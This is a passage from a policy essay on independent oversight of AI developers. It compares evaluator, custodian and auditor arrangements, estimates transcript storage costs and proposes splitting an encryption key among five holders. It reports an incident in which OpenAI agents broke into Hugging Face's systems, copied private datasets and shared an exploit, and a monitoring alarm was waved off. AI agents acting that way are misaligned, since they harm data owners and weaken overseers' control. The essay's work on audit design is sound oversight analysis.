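| Appointment, pay and dismissal outside the developer's control | Not met, despite the lack of a fee | Not met while the company can end the arrangement | Not met while the company can change auditors |
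| Publication without a veto | Partly met, since the text notes important cuts | Possible | Possible |
| Retention with privacy limits | Not met, since the researchers could not recheck everything after leaving | Possible, if a custodian keeps the records | Possible |

Embedded evaluators have an advantage over investigators who arrive two weeks later. They could have noted on 27 June that a monitoring tool had raised an alarm about the agents and that the staff on duty had advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI disclosed both facts only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. But evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for months may come to see its decisions as reasonable, and they could lose their jobs there.

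Legally required audits, such as those under Illinois's SB 315, are harder for a developer to abandon than voluntary promises. But requiring an audit doesn't make the auditor independent if the developer picks and pays the firm.

### What it would cost

Transcripts cost much less to store than to read. If a transcript averages five million tokens, at about four bytes each, it takes up 20 megabytes, and 50,000 transcripts take up one terabyte, which fits on a single ordinary disk. The $400,000 of credits for six days' work on 1,300 transcripts suggests how expensive reading them is. A custodian could store every transcript and pay for a close reading only after an incident or for a random sample.

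Secrecy is a more serious problem. A model's raw reasoning could help a competitor train its own model, which may be one reason OpenAI allowed so few quotations. Keeping many parties' secrets in one place is also dangerous. Hugging Face was storing other people's private datasets when the agents broke in and copied some of them. Intruders with that much access might also alter logs on the machines they control, so a second writer, like a developer, needs to send copies elsewhere.

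The developer can encrypt its records before sending them, so that the custodian stores files it cannot read. But if only the developer has the key, it can refuse to hand it over or claim to have lost it. A better method splits the key among five separate holders in such a way that any three can rebuild it and any two learn nothing. Two holders can then lose their parts without harm. If each holder has a 5% chance of a break-in each year, independently of the others, the chance that thieves get three or more parts is

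10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

A single holder with the whole key would have a 5% chance. The calculation is too optimistic if all five holders use the same software, because one flaw could then expose every part of the key. In July, an agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and posted it on the board, and others were using it within hours.

Three dishonest holders could also open the archive together, and a custodian could delete a file as a favour to the developer. Checkpoints with separate witnesses would reveal the deletion, and a second custodian with its own copy could restore the file. Neither would help if everyone involved got most of their income from the developer. Custodians also lose files by accident, as the operators of certificate logs have, so a rule that counts every gap against the developer would need an exception for gaps the custodian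 caused.

Strict terms can also leave outsiders with no access. OpenAI reached its agreement with the researchers nine days after linking its agents to the attack, and no law required it to do so. If the researchers had insisted on every requirement in the table, OpenAI might have invited nobody, and the public would have had only OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts. A law requiring access would remove this problem. Without one, investigators have to decide each time whether what they can learn justifies the credibility their presence gives the company.
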